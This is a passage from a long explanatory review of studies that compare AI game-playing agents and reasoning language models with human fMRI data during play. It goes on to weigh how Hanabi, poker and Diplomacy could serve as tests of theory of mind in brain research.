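The RL network predicted brain activity best, followed by the imitation networks, the vision network and the untrained network. This order held for nearly all players and layers, but the differences were less than one percentage point of *R*². The untrained network explained 6 or 7% of the variance, so its score was at least six sevenths of the RL network's. One reviewer puts the gain from training at one to two points, but even with a two-point gain, the untrained network would have achieved about three quarters of the RL network's score.

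These scores are averages over the whole brain, including regions where no network predicts much, so the differences could be larger in the regions that matter most. But the maps showing how well each region could be predicted were almost identical for all the networks, with an average correlation of 0.97. Paugam and colleagues had expected each training goal to suit different regions, with the vision network doing best in visual cortex and the RL and imitation networks doing best in areas for movement, but they did not find this pattern. The maps varied much more between players than between networks, with an average correlation between players of only 0.62.

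As the RL and imitation networks got better at their tasks during training, they also got better at predicting brain activity. Once trained, though, a network didn't predict brain activity better on the levels it played better. The RL and imitation networks did poorly on different levels, yet how well they predicted brain activity varied across levels in much the same way (correlations of 0.88 to 0.99), so it depended on something about the levels themselves.

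All the scores fell sharply on two levels that the researchers had kept out of training. The vision network often did worse than guessing each region's average activity. The RL network held up best, but it never learned to play these levels and got no further through them at the end of training than at the start.

The paper's three reviewers questioned how much it proves. They disagreed about why even the untrained network did worse on the withheld levels. One suspected that the RL network hadn't finished learning, and asked how its scores compared with the players'. This objection is serious because a network that plays Mario badly might well predict brain activity only slightly better than a network with random weights. The same reviewer noted that most findings other than the ranking lacked significance tests, and that the players had practised the withheld levels while the networks hadn't.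 That difference in practice makes it unfair to contrast the networks' failure on those levels with human flexibility.

Paugam and colleagues suggest that larger networks with broader training may be needed. Another reviewer pointed out that their results don't support this, because ResNet, with 60 million weights and 1.28 million training photographs, did no better than the untrained network. However, the comparison wasn't quite fair to ResNet, because it processed single frames and so couldn't detect movement, and the researchers tested only one of its layers.

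### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Did the network have a memory? | Did training improve on random weights? | Did successive layers match successive brain areas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross and colleagues | No | Not tested | No |
| Kemtur and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in about 40% of regions | Yes |
| Haberland and colleagues | Only SEED | Yes | Partly, for SEED |
| Paugam and colleagues | No | Yes, but only slightly | No |

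One cause is that Cross and colleagues took features from all four layers of the DQN but only one layer of the autoencoder. Early and late layers together describe both the raw picture and the positions of objects, which gave the DQN an advantage unrelated to reward. Their comparison with a DQN trained on another game avoids this flaw because it used all four layers of both networks, but that DQN had learned from different pictures.

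Differences in training pictures can change which network predicts brain activity better. In a 2024 study of Mario, the Montreal group found that ResNet did better than an RL network in every region. ResNet had learned from a huge variety of photographs and the RL network only from Mario. When the group later gave its RL and vision networks the same pictures, the RL network predicted brain activity better.

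Repetitive graphics may partly explain why networks with random weights predict brain activity so well. Mario reuses the same small images for every enemy, block and jump, so a jump always changes the pixels in much the same way. Even a network with random weights turns that change into a recognisable signal, which the regression can link to the brain's response. The Montreal group also predicted players' brain activity from the contents of the game console's memory, which doesn't show that the brain works like a console. Repetitive graphics can't be the whole explanation, because Atari games are repetitive too, and Haberland and colleagues report that their networks needed training to predict brain activity well.

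The most interesting difference between the networks is memory. Those whose layers lined up with brain areas all had an LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier frames. In the Mario study, each network received only about the last quarter of a second of play, whereas a player remembers an enemy that has just left the screen. The LSTM networks may match brain activity because they use memory as players do. But the blood-oxygen signal is slow, so features that carry information from the past few seconds may predict it better whether or not the brain uses that information in the same way. Giving a network without memory a longer history of frames would help to separate these explanations.

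In all four studies, networks predicted activity well in visual and parietal areas along the dorsal stream and in motor areas. Training usually improved the predictions, but only the Mario study isolated the effect of learning from reward, and that effect was small. Haberland and colleagues cite the Mario study as evidence for the importance of RL. They are right that RL ranked first, but they ignore how narrow its lead was.

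In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained mice and deep RL agents on the same task, which required turning complex sensory input into movement, and compared how the representations in each changed with learning. None of the comparisons above followed both the player and the network as they learned.

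The researchers tried thousands of networks and focused on the one that performed the task best. This was sensible, because choosing the network that best matched the brain would have made a resemblance almost inevitable. As the network learned, its activity came to carry more information about the value of the current situation and about which action to take. The mice's neural activity changed in a very similar way, and recording from neurons avoids fMRI's delay. The result supports the idea that brains and RL networks can arrive at similar representations better than any of the human studies does, but it comes from mice learning a sensorimotor task, not from people playing a game with someone else.

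## Do models that work out the rules resemble it more?

A player who dies in a game after touching a red square usually avoids red squares from then on, and seems to have worked out a rule. A deep Q-network (DQN) adjusts its weights slightly after such a death, and may need many more deaths before it avoids red squares. A model that works out rules as the player does might predict the player's brain activity better than a network that learns only from reward.

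Researchers have tested two kinds of rule-learning model on the brain recordings that Momchil Tomov and colleagues made of 32 people learning unfamiliar grid games. One is an RL agent that chooses among explicit sets of possible rules. The other is a large reasoning model, a language model trained to write out reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models predict the players' brain activity much better than RL agents do, but follow-up tests suggest that this advantage doesn't come from working out the rules.

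### An agent that tests its guesses

In theory-based RL, an agent learns a theory of the game: what kinds of object there are, how each one moves, what happens when two of them touch, and how to win or lose. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent, called EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent). EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, rather than pixels, and expresses its theories in a simple language for describing games. With only ten kinds of object, this language allows more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> different sets of rules.

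EMPA scores possible rules with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta\mid s,a)\ \propto\ p(s\mid\theta,a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here θ is one possible set of rules, *s* is the sequence of game states so far and *a* is the actions taken. The prior, *p*(θ), is how probable those rules seemed before play began. The likelihood, *p*(*s* | θ, *a*), is the probability of those game states given the rules and the actions. The updated probabilities come from multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each candidate set of rules, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

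Suppose an agent controls a blue square in a room with an orange square and a green one. It has three guesses about the green square, each with a probability made up for this example. The most probable guess is that reaching the green square wins the game, so the agent moves straight to it, but nothing happens.

| Guess about green | Probability before | Chance of "nothing happens" under this guess | Probability after |
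|---|---|---|---|
| Touching it wins the level | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Touching it wins, but only while carrying orange | 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| It is a wall | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The products are 0, 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing each by their total of 0.4 gives the last column. The agent's best guess is now that green is a door and orange is its key, so it fetches orange and goes back. One failed prediction has changed its whole plan, whereas a DQN in the same position would have slightly lowered its estimate for one move.

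EMPA plans by using its most probable set of rules to simulate the results of different moves. Because wins are rare, it also scores simulated states higher for reaching a subgoal, such as picking up the key, or for getting closer to one. It also explores deliberately. If it has not yet observed two kinds of object touching, it may make a long plan just to bring them together and learn what happens. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this with random exploration, the agent failed badly at games where the player has to do several things in order before anything useful happens.

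They compared EMPA with 300 people across 90 games, using a measure of learning efficiency:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}}\times\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

Winning all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times the score for winning two of the five in 250,000 steps (0.0000032). EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. A double DQN (DDQN), a refinement of the original network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less on 22. In *Bait*, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while the DDQN hadn't won the third after a million.

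The DDQN starts with no knowledge of objects or goals, so Tsividis and colleagues don't present it as a serious account of how people learn. They use the gap to measure how much such knowledge helps. But EMPA's knowledge suits these games unusually well. The designers wrote the games in the same language that EMPA uses for its theories, so the right rules are among its candidates from the start, which isn't guaranteed for someone new to Minecraft.

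The approach seems fragile. *Synthesizing World Models For Bilevel Planning* describes the rule languages of such agents as restrictive and their planning methods as hard to scale, and introduces a successor, TheoryCoder, to address both problems. In the scanner version of *Bait*, later levels add cannons that fill holes with dirt, and a key that the player has to forge by pushing metal into a mould. An appendix to *Reason to Play* reports that a version of EMPA solved 6% of these levels, compared with 78% for people. Either EMPA couldn't handle the added rules or something went wrong in running it.

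### Rules and revisions in the brain

In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of EMPA's theories in people's brain scans. They had EMPA infer the rules from each person's own play to estimate what that person could have worked out at each moment. They turned each theory into a list of numbers to relate it to brain activity.

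Activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, showed evidence of theories. When EMPA revised a theory, activity changed there and in two areas further back: the occipital cortex, which processes what we see, and the fusiform gyrus, which helps us recognise objects. The prefrontal representation of the theory also briefly strengthened during revisions.

Tomov and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex uses the rules to predict what the player is about to see, and that visual areas compare this prediction with what appears. A mismatch would trigger a revision of the rules. In the example above, the player would expect to win on reaching green, and the mismatch would occur when they didn't.

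The evidence for this sequence is weaker than the evidence for the locations. It comes from effective connectivity, a statistical estimate of how activity in one region influences activity in another. The estimated influence ran from the prefrontal cortex towards the back of the brain during revisions, but the slow and uneven timing of fMRI makes it hard to establish such an order. Revisions also tend to follow noticeable events, such as a death in the game, which would activate visual areas anyway. Tomov and colleagues included visual events and button presses in their regression to allow for this.

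EMPA's theories also predicted brain activity better than a DDQN did, but *Reason to Play* lists seven errors in the DDQN's code. For example, the agent chose between only two of its six actions when exploring. Loading a saved copy also restored only part of the agent and left the network that picks its moves with random weights. The researchers corrected the errors, tried 256 settings for each game and reran the comparison. EMPA's theories still did better in 19 of 23 brain regions.

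That supports the original ranking, although regions in the same brain aren't independent tests. The correlations were tiny, below 0.015 for both. After correction for the number of voxels tested, EMPA's theories predicted almost no activity outside small patches of visual cortex. The newer analysis controlled for more nuisance variables than the original did, and it didn't reproduce the prefrontal result. It also didn't re-examine the moments of revision, so that part of the 2023 paper still rests on its original evidence.

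### Reasoning models learning the same games

*Reason to Play* tested eight large reasoning models on these games: five from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and three from DeepSeek. At each step, a model received a text listing the colour and position of every object, the score and what the player was carrying. The text didn't reveal which object was a key or an enemy. The model replied with a move, and all the earlier steps and its written reasoning stayed in its input. Its weights never changed, so whatever it learned about a game was in that input.

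The written reasoning shows revisions somewhat like EMPA's. In one run of *Zelda*, DeepSeek V3.2 began without knowing which object it controlled. When it chose "up", the dark blue object moved up one square, so the model concluded that it was playing dark blue. Later it died after touching a gold object. It wrote that gold "might be a treasure, but it killed us" and then considered whether gold was an enemy.

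The researchers compared speed of learning by counting the steps each player or model took to win a level for the first time. They then measured the distance between a model's distribution of step counts and the human distribution on a logarithmic scale. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical. If the logarithm is natural, which fits the step counts in the paper, a distance of 0.28 means the counts differ by a typical factor of about 1.3, and 3.07 means a factor of about 22.

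| Model | Distance from human discovery times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model | 0.28 |
| EMPA | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, the furthest reasoning model | 0.65 |
| DDQN | 3.07 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 |

EfficientZero also learns a model of the game, a network that predicts the next state, and uses it to plan. It still learned as slowly as the DDQN, so having a model of the game is not enough to learn at human speed. EMPA and the reasoning models start with knowledge about how games tend to work, while EfficientZero has to learn everything by adjusting its weights.

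These distances make the reasoning models look better than they otherwise would, because they include only levels that a model eventually won. According to the main text, the eight models solved between 11% and 65% of levels, compared with 75% for people and 64% for EMPA. V4-Flash, the least human-like in speed, solved 59%, while V4-Pro wasn't among the top three. An appendix gives much higher rates, from 50% to 87%, probably because it leaves out levels that a model never reached. The comparison also counts moves, not time. The game paused while a model wrote thousands of characters about its first move, but people had 60 seconds per level.

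The reasoning models were less human-like once they had won a level. People needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, EMPA needed 34, and the reasoning models needed between 45 and 88. Some repeated their first winning route exactly, including an unnecessary visit to the door before fetching the key, even when their reasoning had described a shorter route. Smaller models also failed to react when a moving character wasn't where it had been the first time. This rigidity was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek ones, so it may be a weakness of particular models more than of the approach.

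Learning over many games is a harder test, and a model that discovers a new game's rules as fast as people do may not improve with experience as they do. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared people with self-evolving agents, language models that try to carry lessons from one game to the next. One of the three games was a small version of Othello, in which beginners often weaken their later position by flipping as many discs as they can. With practice, people moved fairly steadily from such short-sighted moves to better ones, while the agents' improvements were often noisy and temporary.

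### Predicting the players' brain activity

For the brain comparison in *Reason to Play*, the researchers gave each model the text version of what a person had seen, rather than having it play, and recorded its activity at the end of the input, before it wrote anything. They used this activity to predict the brain activity of 21 of the 32 players. They tested seven of the eight models, leaving out the largest Qwen model because it was too expensive to run.

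The strongest reasoning models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas, while the best RL agent stayed below 0.015. The reasoning models also led, by a smaller margin, in the parietal, frontal and motor areas and in the striatum, a deep structure involved in learning from reward. *From Interaction to Abstraction* reports the same ordering for a single reasoning model, but it adds little independent support because it used the same type of recordings from people learning games.

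These correlations are small, and there is no noise ceiling to judge them against. The more informative result is that trained Qwen models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as copies with random weights. In the Mario study, an untrained network did nearly as well as the trained ones. The type of input may explain part of this difference. A network with random weights still preserves much of a picture's layout, but it turns a written list of colours and coordinates into something far less orderly.

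Bigger models didn't predict brain activity better. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted it best, though it is much smaller than the DeepSeek models. It also wasn't the model that learned most like a person.

If the match came from working out the rules, changing what a model knew about the rules should have changed the score. The researchers tested this with three versions of the prompt. One gave only the available moves, another added general hints, and a third stated the true rules. The scores were about the same. The researchers also cut the record of earlier play to half and then to a tenth of its length. Halving it made almost no difference, and the shorter cut lowered the scores only modestly, even though a model can't infer much about a game's rules when most of the evidence is missing.

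Scrambling the order of the model's activity within an attempt reduced the scores substantially, so the match depends on what was happening in the game at each moment. The researchers likewise conclude that the scores reflect the current state of the game, not learning or planning.

The two main results also come from different conditions. The models played like people when they could write out their reasoning and read it back later. When the researchers took the reasoning away, solve rates fell to between 13% and 31%, with DeepSeek V3.2 dropping from 65% to 18%. The brain comparison used the format without reasoning. It is therefore misleading to combine the results into a claim that the models learn games as people do and that their activity during learning resembles the brain's.

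### Models that see the screen

Oota and colleagues used four models that receive pictures instead of a written list. Two were vision-language models, which take in images and text. The other two were large action models, which developers had trained further to operate software from screenshots. For each brain image, the researchers gave each model four frames of the player's game.

With no instructions, the main vision-language model reached an average correlation of 0.029 across the cortex and the main action model reached 0.027, compared with 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for the DDQN. Reducing the larger models to eight features, the number used for EMPA, lowered their scores only to 0.021 and 0.020. Adding an instruction raised the full models' scores to about 0.047 and 0.045.

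Both studies reduced their baselines to very little, however.

| | *Reason to Play* | Oota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What represented EMPA | Its current theory of the rules | Eight measures, such as surprise and whether the theory had just changed |
| What represented the DDQN | The activity of its layers | How often it chose each action |
| What was missing from EMPA | Its plans, its exploration and the objects' positions | The theory itself, its plans and the objects' positions |

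A theory of the rules changes only when the player discovers something, so even an accurate one can't track things that change several times a second, such as the position of an enemy crossing the room. The larger models received the whole scene at every moment, which gave the regression much more information to work with. A fairer test would use everything EMPA computes, including its current goal and the future it simulates for each plan.

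The DDQN in Oota and colleagues' comparison was weaker still, because the frequencies of its actions don't show how it represents the screen. Their result is evidence only about those frequencies, not about deep RL in general.

EMPA's disadvantage also shrank in a stricter analysis, in which Oota and colleagues corrected for the resemblance between successive brain images. Before the correction, the larger models scored two to nearly four times as high as EMPA. After it, they scored between 0.030 and 0.035 and EMPA scored 0.024, a lead of 25 to 45% that was still statistically significant.

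The paper also describes its model features inconsistently. The main text describes a new set of features for every brain image, but an appendix on players' actions describes them as constant within each level. If the brain analysis used constant features, the scores would show only that brain activity differs between levels. The released data or code would show which description is correct.

### What the instructions changed

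Oota and colleagues used two main prompts. The action prompt asked for the next move and the reason for it. The reasoning prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis of the objects, threats and goals, followed by a recommended move. Both improved the predictions, and the gains were about twice as large in frontal, parietal and motor-planning regions as in early visual areas. Oota and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts improve the representation of goals and planning.

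This result seems to contradict *Reason to Play*, where the prompt hardly mattered, but that study varied how much information about the rules the prompt contained and measured the model's activity before it answered. Oota and colleagues varied the task and measured activity at the end of the answer, after the model had described the scene or chosen a move, so the instruction had more opportunity to affect that activity.

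Seven control prompts make the planning explanation less certain. Scrambled words and requests to describe colours or objects gave low scores, from about 0.006 to 0.029, so adding just any text doesn't produce the benefit. But the action model's highest score, about 0.055, came from a prompt that asked it only to name a key. Since Oota and colleagues didn't control for button presses, part of the match in motor regions could reflect the player's finger movements.

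They then used variance partitioning to separate what each prompt contributed. In the vision-language model, the action prompt had a unique share of 12.4% and the reasoning prompt 9.5%, with the rest shared. In the action model, the unique shares were 25.6% and −8.2%. Oota and colleagues interpret the negative share as a sign that the reasoning prompt was redundant, because training to operate software had already given the model most of what the prompt would elicit.

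The second action model, OS-Atlas, also had a larger unique contribution from the action prompt than from the reasoning prompt, but its reasoning contribution was small and positive. The negative reasoning contribution appeared in only one of the two action models, and it isn't evidence that reasoning makes a model less like a brain.

Oota and colleagues ran a more direct test with Qwen3.5, which writes out its reasoning before a final answer. The model's activity at the end of the reasoning predicted brain activity worse than its activity at the end of the answer (0.012 against 0.031). When they averaged over the whole reasoning, the reasoning score rose to 0.036. The result depends on where they measured the model's activity, and it comes from a single model.

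The larger models were also poor at choosing the moves that people chose. In *Zelda*, both main models matched the player's move about 35% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In *Bait*, the vision-language model matched it 24.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model can therefore predict a player's brain activity slightly better than EMPA does without playing as that person does.

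### Why would a text model match visual cortex?

The highest scores in *Reason to Play* were in the part of the brain that handles vision, and they came from models that received only text. The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that language models bring broad knowledge to a new game, as people do, while the RL agents learned each game from scratch. The second is that verbal descriptions preserve a lot about how things look. People's judgements of which sights or sounds are similar can be predicted fairly well from words, and language activates regions across much of the brain, including visual ones.

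A simpler explanation may be that the text already gave the colour and position of every object, and visual cortex responds to both. This can't be the full explanation, because the DDQN and EfficientZero also received a clean map of each kind of object and did badly. But neither study tested a plain list of object positions as a separate predictor. This simple check would be worth making, because the positions and movement of the ball and paddles in *Pong* accounted for much of what the DQN and the brain had in common. The researchers attribute most of the differences between regions to signal quality.

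To separate the effects of rules from those of images, researchers need moments when the screen is the same but the rules are different. The existing recordings have few of these, because later levels add rules but never reverse one. *Reason to Play* recommends new games in which a safe object becomes deadly partway through. It also suggests pairs of games that differ in a single demand, such as whether players see all the rules from the start or have to discover them. A model that represents only the screen would predict the same brain activity before and after a reversal, while one that tracks the rules would predict a change when the player discovers the reversal. A short questionnaire after the scan could help establish which rules each player had worked out.

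## What would Minecraft, Diplomacy, Hanabi and poker each measure?

Players of the grid games had to work out hidden rules, whereas players of the four games that Mineault and colleagues propose mostly have to work out what other people know or intend. Researchers therefore need moments when the log records what those people actually knew. Hanabi provides the clearest such moments. Poker provides many, but people can play it well without thinking much about anyone else's mind. Diplomacy is the only one of the four built around promises. Minecraft suits studies of teamwork, as long as researchers design the task themselves.

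### Hanabi

Hanabi players work as a team to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points to every matching card in another player's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

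Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to specify the colour and number of all 25 cards the team wants to play, so players also have to work out why a partner chose one hint over another.

Suppose your partner in Hanabi points to one of your cards and says it is red. You can see all the red 1s and 2s but no other red cards, so yours must be one of the two 3s, the two 4s or the 5. The red stack has reached 2, so only a 3 can be played next. If you take the hint literally, your card has a two in five chance of being playable.

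But your partner can see the card. Suppose that this partner gives such a hint with probability 0.9 when the card is playable and 0.1 when it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{playable}\mid\text{hint})=\frac{0.9\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6}=\frac{0.36}{0.42}\approx0.86$$

The literal content of the hint gives a probability of 0.4, and considering why your partner gave it raises that to 0.86. This shift of 0.46 is a measure of theory of mind at a single moment of play. A researcher can calculate the shift for every hint, enter it in a regression with the literal probability, and look for brain regions whose activity varies with the shift.

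The same hint can also mean different things on an identical screen, which almost never happened in the grid games. If the player knows that the partner is a program that picks its hints at random, the chance stays at 0.4. Comparing the two partners would rule out most explanations based on the picture or the words.

Reward is harder to rule out, because a card that is more likely to be playable is also more likely to earn a point. Counting alone can raise the probability that a card is playable to 0.86, for example when six of the seven cards it could be are playable. If a region responds just as strongly in that case, it is probably tracking the expected point rather than the partner's intention.

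The 0.9 and 0.1 are invented, and a real study would have to estimate them from the partner's earlier hints. The answer depends heavily on these values, since with 0.7 and 0.3 the chance rises only to 0.61. The calculation also assumes an ideal reasoner, but a tired player may have missed the point of the hint, so researchers should check the estimate against whether the player then plays the card.

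### Do people really read hints this way?

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) did the literal half of this calculation for thousands of real plays. They counted every combination of cards the player could be holding, given the hints so far and the cards in view, and worked out the chance that each play would fail.

In 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, the predicted failure rate for plays, based only on the literal content of the hints, was 31.4%, but only 5.3% failed. Caution alone doesn't explain the difference, because 15.6% of plays would still have failed if the players had always chosen the card with the lowest literal risk on those same turns.

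How often people's plays failed depended heavily on their partner. In an older set of games, 228 people played with one or more of three programs. Intentional and Full chose hints to prompt a particular next action from the person, while Outer gave informative hints without aiming for a particular action. The literal risk of the cards people played was similar with all three, between 38% and 41%, but their plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full. Two enthusiasts made more than half of these plays, but the difference remained without them and also appeared in comparisons of the same person's games with different programs.

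These results show that partners' choices carried information beyond the literal hint. As Fukushima and colleagues point out, they don't show that players worked out that information by thinking about the partner's mind. A player could just play whichever card the partner hinted most recently. With Full as the partner, that rule would have failed 17.2% of the time, not much more often than the people did. Between human partners, it would have failed 26.7% of the time, five times as often as the players' actual plays. A brain study should therefore use human partners, or a program whose hints a simple rule can't exploit.

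Experience causes a related problem, because regular players publish and memorise conventions, such as the "good touch" principle that partners hint only at cards they expect to be played. A player who knows the convention can remember what a hint means instead of working it out. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners start signalling playable cards in their first game, without any conventions, so beginners may be the better volunteers. But any pair will have its own habits after ten hours together, so changing partners regularly would help.

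### Which moments to mark in Hanabi

Misread hints are particularly useful because the log shows what each player could see. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a misread hint between two language models playing a small version of the game, with three colours and the numbers 1 to 3. Gemini 3 Pro wanted GPT 5.2 to play a red 1, so it gave the hint "1". The hint also pointed to a useless second yellow 1, but Gemini had hinted at that card before and expected GPT to see that only the red one was new. GPT assumed that every hinted card must be playable and chose the older one, when the team had only one life. Software could find similar moments in people's games and mark when the hint arrived and when the card turned out to be wrong. Researchers could then compare brain activity at the two points.

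Hanabi games with three or more players allow a move called the finesse, which requires nested reasoning. Suppose Anna tells Carla that one of Carla's cards is a 2. Carla will assume it fits on the white stack, which needs a 2. Ben, who plays before Carla, can see that the card is a red 2 and that nobody has played the red 1. Anna's hint makes sense only if Ben himself holds the red 1, so he plays his newest card without a hint about it. Ben has to work out what Anna expects Carla to believe. The finesse is easy to identify in a log but probably too rare to be the main measure.

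Hanabi would provide a reasonable number of ordinary moments. The hanab.live games averaged about 21 plays, or ten or eleven per player. If a game lasts 25 minutes, ten hours would give about 250 plays by each person. In the hanab.live games, 42% of plays carried no literal risk. At that rate, about 150 of the 250 plays would be ones in which reading the partner could change the decision.

### AI that plays Hanabi with strangers

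By about 2020, reinforcement learning agents averaged around 24 points out of 25 in two-player Hanabi with copies of themselves. They did badly with other partners because each agent had invented its own private code. General language models did less well at first. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, and the best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced people.

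Newer models have changed this. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models had two hours to write and test a program to play with unfamiliar partners. The finished program played without further help from the model. The researchers tested these programs with bots from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which were trained on a large collection of human games, and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a convention system people use.

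| Player | With itself | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained only by self-play | 24.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid of a network and a program by GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

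The hybrid is a network that learned by playing itself, with a penalty for departing from the program's moves. It scored higher with the convention bot than the 21.1 that bot scored with a copy of itself. These partners are stand-ins for people, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with humans.

The hybrid is also more useful for brain research because it has layers of units that an encoding model can use, which a hand-written program lacks, and it carries information forward from earlier turns.

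Off-belief learning may be even more useful, although it did so badly with the convention bot. It produces a series of networks at different levels. The first level learns to interpret a partner's past actions almost entirely by their literal content, and each higher level infers more from them. When Fukushima and colleagues tested five levels, the gap between predicted and actual failures rose steadily from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points. Researchers could test whether the higher levels predict a Hanabi player's brain activity better than the first. The networks learned the same game by the same method, so this comparison would be much better controlled than one between a language model and a DQN. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the higher levels may infer meanings from actions that no person would.

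Hanabi suits a brain scanner because it is slow and nobody needs to speak. In a two-player game, a player has at most 20 possible moves each turn (five plays, five discards and ten hints), so they could choose from a short menu with a few buttons. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites a finding that people's advantage over AI in Hanabi comes from handling the physical cards, negotiating the rules and coordinating socially. Most of that disappears on a screen. This partly helps the study, because the probability calculation assumes that players use only the information in the game log, which doesn't include facial expressions.

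### Poker

In Texas hold'em, the usual form of poker, each player receives two private cards. The dealer then turns up five shared cards in stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. Players can fold (give up the hand), match the current bet or raise it. If two or more players remain at the end, the best five-card hand wins the pot. If all but one fold, the remaining player wins it without showing any cards, so a player with a weak hand may bluff by betting as if it were strong.

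Bluffing looks like an ideal test of theory of mind, but there is a way to bluff well without considering the opponent at all. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and you bet 100 in the last round. Your opponent has to pay 100 for a chance to win 200. If your bluffs always lose when called and your other bets always win, calling breaks even when the share of your bets that are bluffs is

$$q=\frac{B}{P+2B}=\frac{100}{100+200}=\frac13$$

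where *P* is the pot before the bet and *B* is the bet. A player who bluffs at exactly this rate can't be exploited by calling more or less often. The rule works the same way against a nervous beginner and a professional.

Pluribus, the landmark poker program, took this approach much further. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described it in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). It learned by playing against copies of itself, without any human games. Its training used a measure called regret, which is how much more the program would have won by choosing a different action. In the simplest version of the method, the program chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret:

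$$\sigma(a)=\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b\max(R(b),0)}$$

If raising has a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −20, the program raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. Over many hands, the mixture becomes hard to exploit. During a game, Pluribus also searched a few moves ahead and calculated what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets wouldn't reveal its actual hand.

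The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against professionals, five at a time, and won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game. Pluribus didn't adapt to its opponents' habits or have information about who they were. A program can therefore bluff at a superhuman level without modelling individual opponents, so a bluff in a player's log isn't enough to show theory of mind.

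Language models can play poker to a respectable standard without poker training. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave them detailed rules of good play instead. GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per hundred hands to GTOWizard, a program that plays close to the theoretical optimum. Slumbot, a strong older program, did worse. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports behaviour resembling theory of mind in language models that play poker. If such models do track individual opponents, researchers could test whether they predict a player's brain activity better than a program like Pluribus, which doesn't track individual opponents.

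To isolate theory of mind in poker, researchers should look for moments when a player plays differently than usual because of who the opponent is. For example, a volunteer could face the same cards and bets against one opponent who folds too often and another who almost never folds. A volunteer who bluffs only the first has learned something about them. That may still be a simple habit tied to a name on the screen, so it would help if an opponent changed style partway through and the volunteer had to notice.

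Software can mark bets on weak hands, calculate each player's chance of winning, and identify when someone folded the better hand. It can't distinguish a deliberate bluff from a misjudged bet. Asking players after a sample of hands whether they meant to bluff would give a rough estimate of how often such bets are misjudged.

Poker also helps with the missing noise ceiling, because researchers control the deck. To cancel out luck, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) ran a series of 50 games twice with the same deals, switching the players' seats the second time. A brain study could reuse deals to put many volunteers in the same situation. Their choices would soon diverge, but a hand lasts less than a minute, and the next deal would give them all the same situation again. Fixed decks would work in Hanabi too, though each game runs for many turns before the players can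 start again from the same position.

Poker is the easiest of the four games to play in a scanner because it needs about four buttons and no conversation. Professionals take roughly 40 seconds over a hand, so ten hours would give about 900 hands. Many of these would end in an early fold, and the fast ones leave little time for the blood response to one decision to fade before the next. A simpler game such as Leduc hold'em, which the same paper also used, may be better for this reason. It has a deck of six cards, with one private card for each player and one shared card, so players would meet the same situations repeatedly. This would make the analysis easier, though players would find it tedious.

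Choosing the stakes is harder. People may bluff carelessly with play money because it costs them nothing. With real money, gains and losses produce their own strong brain responses while the player is thinking about an opponent.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a power on a map of Europe before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Before each set of moves, players negotiate in private, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. They then write orders in secret, which all take effect at the same time. Armies of equal strength block each other, so an attack usually needs support from an ally.

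A Diplomacy player has to judge who will keep their promises and decide how far to keep their own. These decisions are the closest to ethical behaviour in any of the four games, although whether betrayal within a game is a moral act is a separate question.

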